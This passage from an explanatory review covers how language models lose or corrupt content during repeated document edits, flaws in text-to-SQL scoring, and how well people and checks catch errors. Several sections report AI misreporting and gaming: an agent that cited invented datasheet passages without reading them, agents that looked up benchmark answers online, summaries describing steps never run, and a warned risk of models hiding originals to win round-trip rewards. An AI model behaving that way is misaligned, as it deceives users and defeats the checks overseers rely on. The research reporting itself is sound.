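Other fields differed too. In single round trips, GPT 5.2 averaged 97.3% in science and engineering but 89.9% on everyday documents. It did better on documents with many numbers and repeated phrases than on prose, though the differences were small. The rigid format that repetitive documents tend to have may have helped. Models do make mistakes when they copy repetitive text, but a ledger that repeats its field names on every line is much easier to follow than a string of 300 identical characters.

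The type of edit also had a small effect. Edits that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting it up or sorting its contents into categories, were harder to reverse than edits to individual pieces of text. Edits that involved a single kind of operation averaged 94.0%, and those that combined five averaged 82.6%.

### Sudden drops

A model's average score falls smoothly, but the scores of individual documents fall mostly in large drops. Laban and colleagues define a critical failure as a round trip in which the score drops by at least ten points. Critical failures account for 81% of GPT 5.4's total loss and a larger share of every other model's.

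By the end of the experiment, 38% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs had at least one critical failure, compared with 55% for GPT 5.4 and 96% for GPT-4o. Critical failures lowered GPT 5.4's score by an average of 26 points across all runs, or about 48 points per affected run. Smaller drops totaled between about 3 and 8 points per run for every model, so nearly all of the difference between good and bad models comes from critical failures.

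Only 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had a critical failure in the first round trip, so a user who checks the first few edits carefully and then stops could easily miss the damage.

The researchers' element counts, mentioned earlier, divide the loss into deletion and corruption:

- coverage = elements in the new version ÷ elements in the original, up to a maximum of 1
- loss from deletion = 1 − coverage
- loss from corruption = coverage − score

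The merged ledger above has four of its five entries, for a coverage of 0.8, and its score is 0.6. It therefore loses 0.2 to deletion and another 0.2 to corruption.

In the 38 fields where such counts made sense, deletion caused 70–73% of the loss for two weaker models, GPT-4o and GPT 5 Nano. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it caused 22–27%, and the rest came from content that was present but wrong. A file that shrinks because content was deleted is easier to notice than one with wrong content, so the better models' errors may be harder to catch.

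The contrast was smaller in a second analysis that sorted individual failures by type, where deletions made up 28% to 43% of every model's failures. The two results are compatible because a file that breaks off halfway counts as one failure in the second analysis but can account for half of the document in the first.

### Why the loss slows down

GPT 5.4 kept 94.3% of the content in its first round trip. At that rate, it would have kept about 56% after ten round trips (0.943¹⁰), but it kept 71.5%.

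| Round trips | GPT 5.4's score | Score if each round trip kept 94.3% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 2 | 89.3% | 88.9% |
| 3 | 85.4% | 83.9% |
| 5 | 79.4% | 74.6% |
| 10 | 71.5% | 55.6% |
| 50 (separate experiment) | 58.7% | 5.3% |

Repeating the same edits is part of the explanation. An environment has about seven edits on average, so most runs repeat some of them before the tenth round trip, and the 50-trip experiment repeated them many times. Laban and colleagues also had models repeat a single edit and its inverse ten times. GPT 5.4 finished with 87% of the content, compared with 67% when it cycled through different edits on the same documents. Once an edit has damaged a document, a model can often repeat that edit with little further loss.

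But the loss slowed before many edits had repeated. GPT 5.4 lost 5.7% of the content in the first round trip and 3.2% of what remained in the fifth. Differences between documents probably explain some of this. If half of the documents never lost anything and the other half lost 11.4% in every round trip, the average loss in the first round trip would still be 5.7%. But the average score after ten would be 65%, compared with 56% if every document lost 5.7% each time, because half of the documents would still be intact. Consistent with this explanation, 45% of GPT 5.4's runs never had a critical failure.

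You therefore can't predict a model's score after ten round trips from its score after one. The average after ten doesn't describe a typical document very well either. With GPT 5.4, a score of 71.5% more often reflects a mix of nearly intact and badly damaged documents than a loss of a little over a quarter of the content in every document.

The loss slowed, but the scores of GPT 5.4 and the three other models in that experiment were still falling after 50 round trips.

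### Document size and distractors

Laban and colleagues tested the effect of document size by cutting five long documents down to shorter versions and asking GPT 5.4 to make the same edits to each version.

| Document size | After 2 interactions | After 20 interactions |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 97.3% | 91.4% |
| 4,000 tokens | 94.1% | 79.0% |
| 10,000 tokens | 90.1% | 59.9% |

The score measures the share of content that survives. If a model had the same small chance of getting each value wrong, longer documents would contain more errors, but the score would be about the same at every length. The drop in the table means that either the chance of an error per value rises with length, or a long document gives the model more opportunities to make a single mistake that ruins a large part of it. The results are noisy because there are only five documents. For example, the 6,000-token versions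 scored 98.7% after two interactions, higher than the shortest ones.

Distractors (irrelevant files) had little effect at first and more later on. Without them, GPT 5.4 scored 94.7% instead of 94.3% after two interactions, and 77.8% instead of 71.5% after 20. The three other models in this comparison also finished 3 to 8 points higher without distractors. A short test would have suggested that they are almost harmless.

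*DocOps* (2026) supports the finding about long tasks with a different method. It had agents edit documents in their native file formats and checked the edited files directly, without reversing the edits. Agents did substantially worse when they had to keep track of many dependent steps or preserve the file's structure.

### The effect of tools

In the main experiment, models had to write out every document in full. Laban and colleagues also tested four models with a simple harness that let them read, write and delete files, run Python and declare the task finished. All four did worse with the harness than without it, even though a short script can split a ledger without retyping any amounts.

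| Model | After 2, no tools | After 2, with tools | After 20, no tools | After 20, with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 89.2% | 71.5% | 68.3% |
| GPT 5.2 | 92.7% | 90.7% | 66.1% | 63.4% |
| GPT 5.1 | 90.8% | 83.2% | 60.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT 4.1 | 88.9% | 84.4% | 49.5% | 40.4% |

The harness even had an advantage with distractors. It listed their names but didn't put their contents in the prompt, and the models opened fewer than a quarter of them.

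The researchers point to the overhead of using tools. Models with tools took in two to nearly five times as many input tokens as models without them, because each step adds to the text they must process. Models tend to do worse with long inputs.

The models also didn't use code as much as they could have. GPT 5.4 used code alone for 45% of its edits and wrote the files out itself for 49%, while GPT 5.1 used code alone for only 15%. The experiment therefore compares models that have a choice of tools with models that have none. To find out whether generated programs are more reliable than direct transformation, researchers would have to make the models use code for every edit.

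The harness also lacked a tool for changing part of a file. To correct one amount in a ledger, the model had to write a script or rewrite the whole ledger. Commercial coding agents have such tools. Claude's edit tool searches for a piece of text and replaces it, and OpenAI's Codex applies a patch, as the programmer Simon Willison explains on a blog about AI. Both methods leave the rest of the file unchanged. They would help more with small corrections than with edits that reorganise everything, such as splitting the ledger.

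Models can also be worse at using tools they haven't trained with. In July 2026, software developer Armin Ronacher found that two newer Claude models, Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, made more malformed requests than older Claude models when using the edit tool in Pi, a coding harness. Ronacher suspects that the newer models trained with Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and adapted too closely to its format. The problem disappeared when Ronacher turned on a setting that enforces the correct format. Malformed requests are easier to detect than a changed amount, but they show that a model's results in one harness may not carry over to another.

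In the May clarification, Microsoft's researchers said that their simplified harness doesn't represent commercial systems built for particular kinds of work, which can reduce the damage with repeated checks, specialised tools and human oversight. They described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test of long work with little supervision, and said that it doesn't measure whether users get what they want. These limits are reasonable, but the clarification gives no measurements of how much commercial systems reduce the loss.

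*RevGuard* (2026) describes one such safeguard. Before an agent edits a document, the system sets out which parts the agent may change and what must stay the same. The agent then previews its changes, and the system accepts them only if they keep to those terms and the document hasn't changed in the meantime. In the paper's tests, Git, the version-control system that most programmers use, merged some edits that deliberately violated the terms without reporting any conflict. Git's conflict check covers only whether two sets of changes fit together, so it can miss an unauthorised change.

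### Errors that a round trip hides

Suppose the model puts the taxi fare in the supplies file but keeps the word "travel" in its category column. When the model merges the files, the entry returns to its original place and the ledger scores 100%. But the treasurer who wanted the travel file would have received one without the taxi fare.

Errors can also cancel if the model makes the same mistake in both directions. If it uses the wrong exchange rate, it may multiply every amount by that rate when converting to euros and divide by it when converting back, which restores the original amounts. Laban and colleagues consider this very unlikely because models are random. But randomness offers little protection against errors that repeat from run to run, as some did in Mehta's experiment with software bugs.

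In DELEGATE-52, GPT 5.4's score drops add up to 32.7 points per run, but its average final loss was 28.5 points. The difference suggests that its scores sometimes went up again, as they would if a later edit happened to repair some earlier damage.

The researchers inspected documents with low scores and found that content was missing or corrupted. This is good evidence that the benchmark rarely raises false alarms. But this check reveals little about errors the benchmark misses, because those would be in documents with high scores.

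A model could also get a perfect score by returning the ledger unchanged, because there would be nothing to merge and the original would come back intact. To find out how often this happened, the researchers had GPT 5.4 classify 12,409 edits from the experiment by whether the tested model had attempted them, regardless of whether the result was correct. The model had attempted all or part of the edit in 93.8% of cases. It had returned the input unchanged, produced an empty file or written something unrelated in only 3.0%. Even in the lowest-scoring round trips, 82.3% of the edits were real attempts, so skipped edits don't explain the low scores.

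Partial attempts are a bigger concern. They made up 16.7% of the edits in the sample and 9.5% of those from round trips with nearly perfect scores. A model that does half an edit has less to undo, which makes a high score easier to get. Laban and colleagues conclude that their scores may slightly overstate what models can do. The percentages don't translate directly into rates for the whole benchmark, because the researchers chose the sample to cover all score levels.

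The method could also make models look worse than they are in practice, because half of the edits reverse earlier ones, which users seldom ask for. If both halves of GPT 5.4's first round trip did equal damage, each edit kept about 97.1% of the content, since 0.971 squared is 0.943. But we can't tell from the score whether the damage was equal. If merging is harder than splitting, a user who only wants to split ledgers would lose less than the benchmark suggests.

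### Edits with no inverse

Many data transformations discard information on purpose. If a model converts "4 March 2026" and "04.03.26" to the same format, the result doesn't show how each date was originally written. Similarly, a form filled in from a contract doesn't contain enough information to reconstruct the contract. Round trips therefore can't test these tasks as they are ordinarily done.

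Laban and colleagues get around this in some cases by having the model save the missing information, such as the positions of the ledger entries, in a separate file. That makes more edits reversible, but it gives the model an extra task that a real user might not have asked for.

In the benchmark's small experiment with images, nine image models edited six photographs and then tried to reverse the edits, for instance by giving trees autumn colours and then making them green again. The best final scores were between 28% and 30%, far below those for text. The researchers see this as evidence that image models damage documents much more than text models do, but some of the gap must come from the edits themselves. "Green" doesn't specify the exact shades in the original photograph, so even a perfect editor would lose points.

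For some tasks, we can calculate how much of the error is unavoidable. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) asked 19 models to turn percentages into phrases such as "possible" and then turn the phrases back into percentages. If a model divides the scale evenly among five phrases and always translates each one back into the middle of its range, it will still be wrong by five percentage points on average. A model that ignores the phrase and always answers 50% will be wrong by 25 points on average, and four of the 19 models did no better than that.

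Chemistry has a similar problem. *Round-trip Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested two chemistry models, ChemDFM and LlaSMol. In one round trip, each model proposed starting materials for a molecule and then predicted what they would produce. Another round trip reversed these steps.

| Model | Molecule → starting materials → molecule | Starting materials → molecule → starting materials |
|---|---|---|
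| ChemDFM | 3.2% | 54.7% |
| LlaSMol | 53.5% | 30.4% |

The figures are the share of round trips that returned exactly the original. There are often several ways to make a molecule, so in the second kind of round trip a model can do both steps well and still return different starting materials. In the first kind, correct steps should return the same molecule, so ChemDFM's 3.2% probably reflects real mistakes.

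The paper also uses round trips for training, rewarding a model when the round trip restores the original. Laban and colleagues suggest that their benchmark could be used for training too, but warn that a model might learn to leave documents unchanged or to hide a copy of the original in its output. Training would also have to reward the model for making the edit.

### Evidence from translation

Machine translation researchers have used round trips the longest, and *INVAR-Agri* (2026) reviews some of their work. Early work found that a bad translation can still yield the exact original text when translated back. If software translates the idiom "tit for tat" word for word, a word-for-word translation back into English restores it, even though the foreign version makes no sense. The early work also found almost no correlation between a translation's quality and its round-trip score. Later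 measures that compare meaning instead of words were better at ranking whole translation systems but still weak at picking out individual bad sentences.

The same could hold for data. DELEGATE-52 averages hundreds of runs for each model, so it may rank models well even if a single round trip doesn't reliably show whether a particular ledger is right.

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) measured how useful a round trip is for finding individual errors. The researchers used round trips to choose which of 3,000 translations from Pali, an ancient Indian language, a person should review. The 20% whose round trips lost the most wording contained 139 major errors, roughly two-thirds of the total. A random 20% would have contained about 40.

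However, a simpler score that combined how unusual the source passage was with how far the translation differed from other translations of it caught 147 errors, or 71.0%. Adding the round trip to this score raised the share only to 72.5%. The 3,000 translations included an unusually large number of risky ones, so the method might perform differently on a normal set.

Some researchers drop the reverse step and let the changes accumulate. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models passed a text along a chain of translations. Longer chains distorted the text more, and adding languages or models often made this worse. Lower temperatures and stricter prompts reduced the distortion. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) had models repeatedly paraphrase their own paraphrases of medical text, and a growing share of the results expressed more certainty than the original. Random sampling didn't cause this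 distortion, so lowering the temperature is unlikely to fix it.

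## Audits of runs that were scored as successes

A scoring program can pass a run that should have failed. The output may match the reference answer by coincidence, the reference answer may be wrong, or the model may have given the right value without reading the data. Researchers look for such cases by re-examining results that a benchmark accepted, or by planting a fault and checking whether the scoring program detects it. Much of this work concerns SQL, the standard language for querying databases.

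### Queries that pass by coincidence

Suppose a shop wants a list of customers who have placed more than one order. Its database has a table of orders and a table of order lines, with one line for each product in an order. The right query counts each customer's orders:

```sql
SELECT customer FROM orders
GROUP BY customer
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

A model writes a query that joins the two tables first, so it counts order lines:

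```sql
SELECT customer FROM orders
JOIN order_lines ON order_lines.order_id = orders.order_id
GROUP BY customer
HAVING COUNT(*) > 1
```

Whether anyone notices depends on the data:

| | Test database | The shop's database |
|---|---|---|
| Ames | two orders, one line each | two orders, one line each |
| Brandt | one order with one line | one order with three lines |
| Right query returns | Ames | Ames |
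| Model's query returns | Ames | Ames and Brandt |

Benchmarks usually score a query by execution accuracy. They run the query and a reference query on one database and accept the query if the results match. The model's query passes on the test database above.

Real benchmarks have accepted queries with nearly the same fault. *The Stochastic Shift* (2026) describes one that lacked the keyword DISTINCT, which removes duplicates, and passed because the test database had no duplicates. A query with a missing condition can also pass if every record in the test data meets that condition. *Taming SQL Complexity* (2025) adds that when a test database has little data, the reference query and many wrong queries all return nothing, so the wrong queries count as correct.

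Two queries are equivalent only if they give the same result on every possible database, and no general procedure can decide whether they do. Researchers therefore look for a database on which the results differ, which would prove that the queries are not equivalent. The queries may still not be equivalent if the search finds no such database.

### Searching for a database that exposes the error

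Zhong, Yu and Klein (2020), in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites*, built a set of test databases for each question in Spider, a widely used benchmark of questions and reference queries. Their method has three steps:

1. Make near copies of the reference query, each with one change, such as "34 or over" to "over 34", or a dropped condition. There were 94 per question on average.
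2. Fill the database with random data, 1,000 times over. Include values from the reference query and values close to them, so that borderline cases occur.
3. Keep a random database only if it gives different results for the reference query and some near copy that none of the databases kept so far could tell apart from it.

This left an average of 42 databases per question, and a query had to match the reference on all of them. Spider's original databases missed about 5% of the near copies, while the 1,000 random ones missed less than 1%. One near copy that the random databases missed replaced "younger than the average dog" with "no older than the average dog", because random data rarely contains a dog of exactly average age.

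Zhong and colleagues then rescored 21 systems on Spider's 1,034 development questions. Accuracy fell by an average of 6.5 percentage points, with drops ranging from 3.6 points on the easiest questions to 11.0 on the hardest. These drops are measured as shares of all questions, so the share of accepted queries that were wrong is higher. If a system had originally passed 65% of the questions, a drop of 6.5 points would mean that one in ten of its accepted queries was wrong. The ranking of the systems hardly changed overall, though it changed more on the hardest questions.

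Tests on random data can also reject correct queries. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a basketball database that records both teams' scores and whether team A won. A randomly generated version may contain a game that A won with fewer points. A query that compares the scores would then fail the test, although it would be right for every real game.

The 21 systems date from 2020 or earlier, but newer ones have the same problem. In *SynSQL*, Habibollah and Rafiei (2026) had a language model create a second database to suit each question, and accepted a query only if it matched the reference on both databases. Accuracy fell by 3 to 14 points for most of the ten systems they tested. GPT 5.4 originally passed 54 (40%) of 135 difficult questions from Spider 2.0. Of those 54 queries, 14 (26%) failed on the second database when GPT-4.1 Mini had created it, and 19 (35%) failed when Gemini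 3 Flash had.

Some of those queries may be acceptable, since a model can invent data that couldn't occur in the real database. Other errors probably went undetected, because on about a fifth of the Spider 2.0 questions the reference query returned nothing from the new database, and a wrong query can easily match an empty result.

*SpotIt* (Klopfenstein, He and colleagues, 2025) searched more systematically. Its software treats the contents of a small database as unknowns, writes each query's result as a formula, and uses a solver to look for contents that make the two results differ. If one query selects numbers above 1 and the other selects numbers above 2, the solver would return a table with a single row containing 2. If the solver finds no difference, the queries are equivalent on all databases up to the size it searched, though not necessarily on larger ones.

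They applied this to ten systems on BIRD, a benchmark with larger and messier databases than Spider's. Measured accuracy dropped by between 11.3% and 14.2%, and the ranking changed substantially. But when they examined the disagreements, they found that the reference query was often wrong.

One question was about the youngest patient with an abnormal level of a certain protein. The database marks normal levels as "-" or "+-", so the query should exclude both. The reference query excluded only "-", because whoever wrote it put the second condition in a form that the database treats as false. All ten systems wrote queries that differed from the reference query. Nobody had noticed the error because, on BIRD's own data, the reference query and the generated query shown in the paper both returned 28 August 1989.

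In another case, neither query was clearly wrong. The question was how many male patients examined between 1995 and 1997 had Behçet's disease and did not stay in hospital. The reference query counted examinations and the model's query counted patients, but both returned 2. A hospital manager measuring workload might prefer to count examinations, while a researcher measuring how common the disease is would need to count patients.

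A stricter check can also reject correct queries. *The Stochastic Shift* reports that one method, which asked a language model to invent counterexamples, rejected about 32% of correct queries.

### Errors in the reference queries

In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin and Zhu (2026) measured how often benchmark examples contain annotation errors. An AI agent examined each question and its reference query and ran test queries on the database. SQL experts then reviewed everything the agent had flagged and looked for similar mistakes elsewhere. Of the 498 examples from BIRD Mini-Dev, a subset of BIRD, 263 (52.8%) contained errors, as did 76 of 121 (62.8%) from a version of Spider 2.0.

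These figures include ambiguous questions, which account for 78 of the 263 examples in BIRD Mini-Dev. The most common problem, with 152 examples, was that the person who wrote the query had misunderstood the data. For instance, an event could have several rows in the budget table, but the reference query didn't add them up. Other queries counted kindergarten children among pupils in grades 1 to 12, swapped latitude and longitude, or stopped at midnight at the start of the last day, leaving out almost everything that happened that day.

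To see how much this affected scores, the researchers drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set. They corrected 48 of them, and ran 16 systems on both the original and the corrected versions. Twelve systems scored higher after the corrections and four scored lower. The largest gain was from 62% to 81%, and the largest loss was from 56% to 52%. The ranking changed a great deal:

| System | Rank on original questions | Rank on corrected questions |
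|---|---|---|
| Contextual-SQL | 1 | 7 |
| OpenSearch-SQL | 2 | 11 |
| GSR | 4 | 13 |
| GenaSQL | 6 | 1 (tied) |
| CHESS | 7 | 1 (tied) |
| MAC-SQL | 14 | 5 |

With only 100 questions, a few answers can change the order of systems with similar scores. Even so, the original 100 questions ranked the systems much as BIRD's full development set does, with a rank correlation of 0.85. The ranking after the corrections had a correlation of only 0.32 with the original ranking.

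On average, 16.4 questions per system changed from wrong to right, and 8.0 changed from right to wrong. For a system that originally passed 60 questions, losing eight would mean that more than one in eight of its successes were later marked wrong. Rescoring doesn't account for all of these changes. The researchers also reworded 19 of the questions and ran the systems again, so some systems may have written a different query the second time.

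When a reference query is wrong, a system can pass by making the same mistake. In five of the questions, the reference query left out DISTINCT when counting, much like the query that counts order lines. CHESS included DISTINCT and failed all five. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, left it out on two of them and passed both.

Jin and Zhu also found questions where a wrong query still passed after they had corrected the reference. One was about the slowest third lap in the history of the French Grand Prix. The database stores lap times as text, so a query that sorts them alphabetically puts "11:00" before "2:05". Such a query still passed because no lap in the data was slow enough to expose the error. Jin and Zhu added a lap of just over 11 minutes, and made similar changes to the data for five other questions. These changes had little effect on the ranking, so most of the reshuffling came from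 the other corrections.

### Reference answers for data pipelines

*ELT-Bench* (2025) tests agents on complete data pipelines, in which they extract data from sources such as files and databases, load it into a warehouse, and transform it into tables for analysis. The benchmark's creators ran and checked every pipeline by hand, but Zanoli, Giovannini and colleagues still found many errors in the benchmark in *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026). Tengjun Jin, the lead creator of ELT-Bench, took part in this audit and also led the audit of BIRD.

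An agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced 46 of the 203 required tables correctly. In 81 of the 100 tasks, it produced output but at least one column didn't match the reference. A second model examined each of the 660 mismatched columns and tried to find a query that would reproduce the reference values. A data engineer then reviewed its reports. The agent was at fault for 442 columns and the benchmark for 218. Of the 81 failed tasks, 67 (82.7%) had at least one column where the benchmark was at fault.

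Most of the benchmark's errors came from the scoring program rejecting harmless differences. For example, the agent gave Aruba's economic growth as 0.0441, while the reference value was 4.41 because it was in per cent, so the program marked all 178 values in that column wrong. In 30 columns, the reference values made no sense. One column was supposed to mark posts by a forum's most influential user, but marked those of two users who ranked around 306th by reputation. Three engineers wrote their own queries for these 30 columns, but pairs of them agreed on only 58% of the columns on average, so the researchers dropped the columns instead of correcting them.

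The same agent's score rose from 46 tables to 66, and a second agent's rose from 41 to 66.

This audit can't show how many of the original 46 successes were false, because the researchers only examined failures. While testing the new scoring program, three engineers checked 15 columns that both the old and new versions had accepted, and agreed that all 15 were correct. With such a small sample, the true rate of false passes could still be as high as 18%. Because the engineers compared the output with the reference, they could also have missed an error that appeared in both.

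### Checking the computation as well as the answer

An auditor can examine how the system got its answer instead of looking for more test data. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who wants to find the region where active customers brought in the most revenue each, on average, during the previous quarter. Trial accounts shouldn't count. A system could add up revenue instead of averaging it, or include the trial accounts, and still name the right region.

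A trace is the record of a computation, including the query that the system ran. Dutta and Moharir wrote a program that checks four things about it:

- The query runs.
- The tables and columns it uses exist.
- Its joins, filters, grouping, totals, sorting and limits match those of the reference query.
- The final answer follows from the query's result.

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, was tested on 100 questions from BIRD Mini-Dev with three kinds of prompt. The last column shows how many of the right answers came from a computation that failed the check.

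| The model writes | Right answers | Right answers that failed the check |
|---|---|---|
| Only the query | 20 | 11 (55.0%) |
| A summary of the steps, then the query | 22 | 13 (59.1%) |
| A structured plan, then the query | 24 | 11 (45.8%) |

These percentages are probably too high as estimates of how often a right answer comes from a wrong computation. Dutta and Moharir acknowledge that the program can reject a valid query because it is written differently from the reference. The reference queries may also be wrong, since they come from the benchmark in which Jin and Zhu found errors in more than half of the examples. A correct query could therefore fail the check because it doesn't repeat the reference's mistake.

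The percentages are also uncertain, because there are so few right answers. For the first prompt, the 95% confidence interval runs from 32% to 77%, and the intervals for all three prompts overlap too much to tell which is best. The percentages are high partly because the model's accuracy was low with this simple setup. A system that answered most questions correctly could produce the same number of suspect answers and have a much lower percentage. As a share of all 100 questions, the suspect answers are 11% to 13%, close to the 11 points that Zhong and colleagues found on Spider's hardest questions.

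The second prompt also gives some idea of how far users can rely on a model's description of its own work. Of the 100 queries, 83 ran, but the summary, query and answer were consistent in only 67. In most of the other 16 that ran, the summary presumably described steps that the query didn't carry out, which a user who read only the summary couldn't detect.

### Faults planted on purpose

In *Fidelity Is Not Enough*, Ye and Lin (2026) of the chipmaker Infineon describe an AI agent that engineers there use to look up values in datasheets, the documents that specify how an electronic component behaves. During development, a Qwen model passed the accuracy check on every question, but the log showed that it had never used the tools for reading the datasheet. It had also made up the passages it cited as sources.

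The cause was constrained decoding. The developers had asked for output in a fixed format, and the software that ran Qwen applied the format from the first token. This blocked the token that begins a request to use a tool, so the model could only fill in the answer. With Anthropic's models, the same setting applied only to the final answer and caused no trouble.

Ye and Lin don't establish where the correct values came from. The model may have memorized them in training, since the datasheets are public. Ye and Lin also found later that their prompts had leaked the answers, and they reran the main experiments after fixing this.

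To catch such cases, they wrote two rules based only on which tools an agent used. The first flags a run if the agent never used a tool to navigate the datasheet. The second flags a run if the agent used one but never searched the full text or extracted a table, the two ways it could have double-checked the value.

They then planted 50 faults. For each of 25 values, they ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 once without the first group of tools and once without the second, and set the answer to one known to be right. The two rules caught all 50 faults, while scoring the output caught none.

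Both results follow from the experiment's design. The faults removed exactly the tools whose absence the rules detect, so the rules had to catch them. Ye and Lin say this recall holds "by construction". Output scoring had to miss the faults because every answer was right. The experiment confirms that the rules work as intended, but it doesn't measure how many silent failures they would catch in practice.

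The false-alarm result is more informative. The rules flagged none of 207 ordinary runs with correct answers. Many of these runs repeated the same question, so Ye and Lin don't treat them as independent. They put the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 4%, counting each combination of model and question once. The limit is 11% if only the 25 questions count as independent.

There is little evidence from real use so far. Of the 126 jobs the service had handled, only 14 had logging and were of a kind the rules could flag, and the rules flagged none of them. A person had found the original Qwen failure by reading a log.

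### Taking the input away

If a model answers a question about a missing document or image, the answer can't have come from the input. OpenAI tested for this by deleting the images from CharXiv, a set of questions about charts in scientific papers. Its o3 model still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did so 9% of the time.

Ye and Lin ran a similar test on their datasheet agent, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.1. The tools returned empty pages in half of the runs and pages from a different component's datasheet in the other half. The agent answered in 8 of 100 runs, never correctly, and declined or failed to answer in the rest.

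Two of the eight answers seem to have come from memory, and the other six were accurate readings of the wrong datasheet. For instance, when asked for a light sensor's operating temperature, Claude copied a row about a motor driver.

The two rules about tool use can't detect this, because the agent did use its tools. Checking whether the quoted text appears in the right datasheet works better. In 11 of the runs with the wrong datasheet, including five in which it then declined to answer, the agent recorded a quotation. None of these quotations appeared in the right datasheet.

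The results from the two companies aren't directly comparable, because a model has nothing to look at when a chart is missing, while an agent with tools can detect that a page is empty and try another one. Neither test measures how often a model invents a value when only part of the input is missing, such as one page of a long contract. Partly missing input is probably more common in practice.

### Whether models mention problems in the data

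A flawed result is less dangerous if the model warns the user about the flaw. Chen and Arifuzzaman's *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold* tests whether models give such warnings when they prepare raw data for analysis. It gives the example of a file that lists the members of the S&P 500 share index on each date, with all the companies' symbols in a single cell. A program that reads only the first symbol in each cell would produce a normal-looking table of returns for one company instead of 500.

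The benchmark has 33 tasks based on ten data collections, including river levels, loan records and food inspections. Each collection contains known hazards, such as mixed units, missing periods or sources that disagree. Some prompts mention a hazard, and others leave the model to find it. A program scores whether the data are right and, separately, whether the model's written answer mentions the hazard. A model can therefore get credit for correct data even if it fails to report the hazard, or for reporting the hazard even if its data are wrong.

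Claude Haiku 4.5 mentioned 74% of the relevant hazards when it worked in an ordinary loop of reading files and running code. It mentioned 90% when the researchers added a planning step before the work and a review after it. The planning step set out the goals, the files to use and the points the answer should cover, but the researchers gave it no task-specific information beyond the prompt. On tasks where the prompt gave no hint, the rate rose from 57% to 74%. The larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned 85% without the extra steps.

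Chen and Arifuzzaman conclude that silent failure in this kind of work depends largely on what the model is asked to report. Their results support this for Haiku, but some of the improvement may come from how its answers were read. In 15% of its ordinary runs, Haiku wrapped its answer in an extra layer of formatting. The original scoring rejected these answers even when the content was acceptable, while the new setup could read them. This difference accounts for nearly half of the rise in the overall task score, and the researchers couldn't determine how much it contributed to the rise in warnings.

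The planning step accounted for 57% of the gain in the overall score, while sending work back for correction after the review accounted for only 6%. Two weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, did not benefit from the setup.

The type of hazard also made a large difference. In their ordinary runs, Sonnet and Haiku almost always mentioned units that needed converting, but almost never mentioned that a file's format differed from the one described in the documentation supplied with it. Sonnet failed to mention this mismatch in 18 of 19 cases, and Haiku in all 18.

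The scoring program searches for keywords, so it could miss a warning in unusual words or count one that shows little understanding. It also measures only the share of real hazards that appear in the model's output, so output that listed every conceivable problem would score well, even though users would soon stop reading the warnings.

### Honest errors and faked successes

A model that counts order lines instead of orders has made an honest error, because it tried to do the task and reported the result it got. An agent can also cheat by making a task look finished when it isn't, or by getting the expected answer in a way the user didn't intend. Some of the agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested cheated by looking up a benchmark's answers online.

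It can be hard to tell from the output whether a model has cheated. The software prevented Qwen from opening the datasheet, but the quotations the model invented look like an attempt to deceive. The log showed that the model hadn't read the datasheet, but the developers had to check their own settings to find out why.

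## Studies of whether people and automatic checks notice the errors

The harm a wrong output does depends partly on whether anyone catches it first. A person can read the output, a model can review it, or an ordinary program can test it against fixed rules.

### People

Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models in *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*. (This is a different group from the Zhou and colleagues who studied LeetCode problems.) The models all date from 2023 or earlier, so the experiment is now mostly of historical interest. One of its five sets of tasks consisted of 730 data transformations, such as extracting the domain from an email address or listing a patient's drugs in alphabetical order. The researchers also recruited people online to judge whether the models' answers were correct, incorrect or not really answers.

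The participants often accepted wrong answers, usually 10% to 40% of them, according to Engadget's *Advanced AI chatbots are less likely to admit they don't have all the answers*. They judged answers reliably only on easy additions and on a wider range of anagrams. Anagrams are much easier to check than to solve, because a reader only has to see whether "quoting" uses the letters in "ngiotuq".

Most data transformations are harder to check. In one of the study's examples, a user wants to cut 15 minutes from each of the two keynote talks on a conference agenda so that the day ends earlier. Everything after the first talk should start 15 minutes earlier, and everything after the second 30 minutes earlier. An answer that moved the whole afternoon by 15 minutes would look just as tidy, and a reader would have to redo the subtraction to notice the mistake.

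People who don't redo the work have to judge it by appearance. This can work for a colleague's output, because someone who rushes tends to leave signs such as typos and uneven formatting. A model's wrong output often has no such signs. The lamp's wrong price of 64.00, for example, appears in the same neat JSON as the right price would. Zhou and colleagues found that early models often produced text that was obviously not an answer, while models trained to follow instructions gave plausible wrong answers. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes the same problem in newer products, and adds that people might stop checking altogether if models are right often enough.

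This explanation fits the results, but the experiment didn't test it directly. To do that, researchers would have to show people the same wrong values in a neat version and an untidy one.

Most of the participants were also non-experts, and an accountant checking a ledger might do better. But experts don't always agree on what counts as an error. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (Gun, 2026) mentions a test in which two experts judged whether 100 of a model's quotations meant the same as the original wording. They disagreed on 17.

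Spreadsheet researchers have measured detection more directly, by planting errors. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight errors, first alone and then in groups of three, and took steps to stop them from rushing. Working alone, they found 63% of the errors. The groups found 83%, but only by pooling the errors their members had already found alone.

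If the three members of a group had missed errors independently, together they would have found about 95% of them (1 − 0.37³). The groups found fewer, which suggests that some errors were hard for everyone to find, and this limits how much a second reviewer can add. In other experiments with planted spreadsheet errors, individuals found between about half and two-thirds of them.

If a model gets 20 of a table's 1,000 rows wrong and a reviewer notices 63% of the wrong rows, about seven remain. A reviewer of real output may well do worse than Panko's students, because errors are rarer and the reviewer has less reason to expect them.

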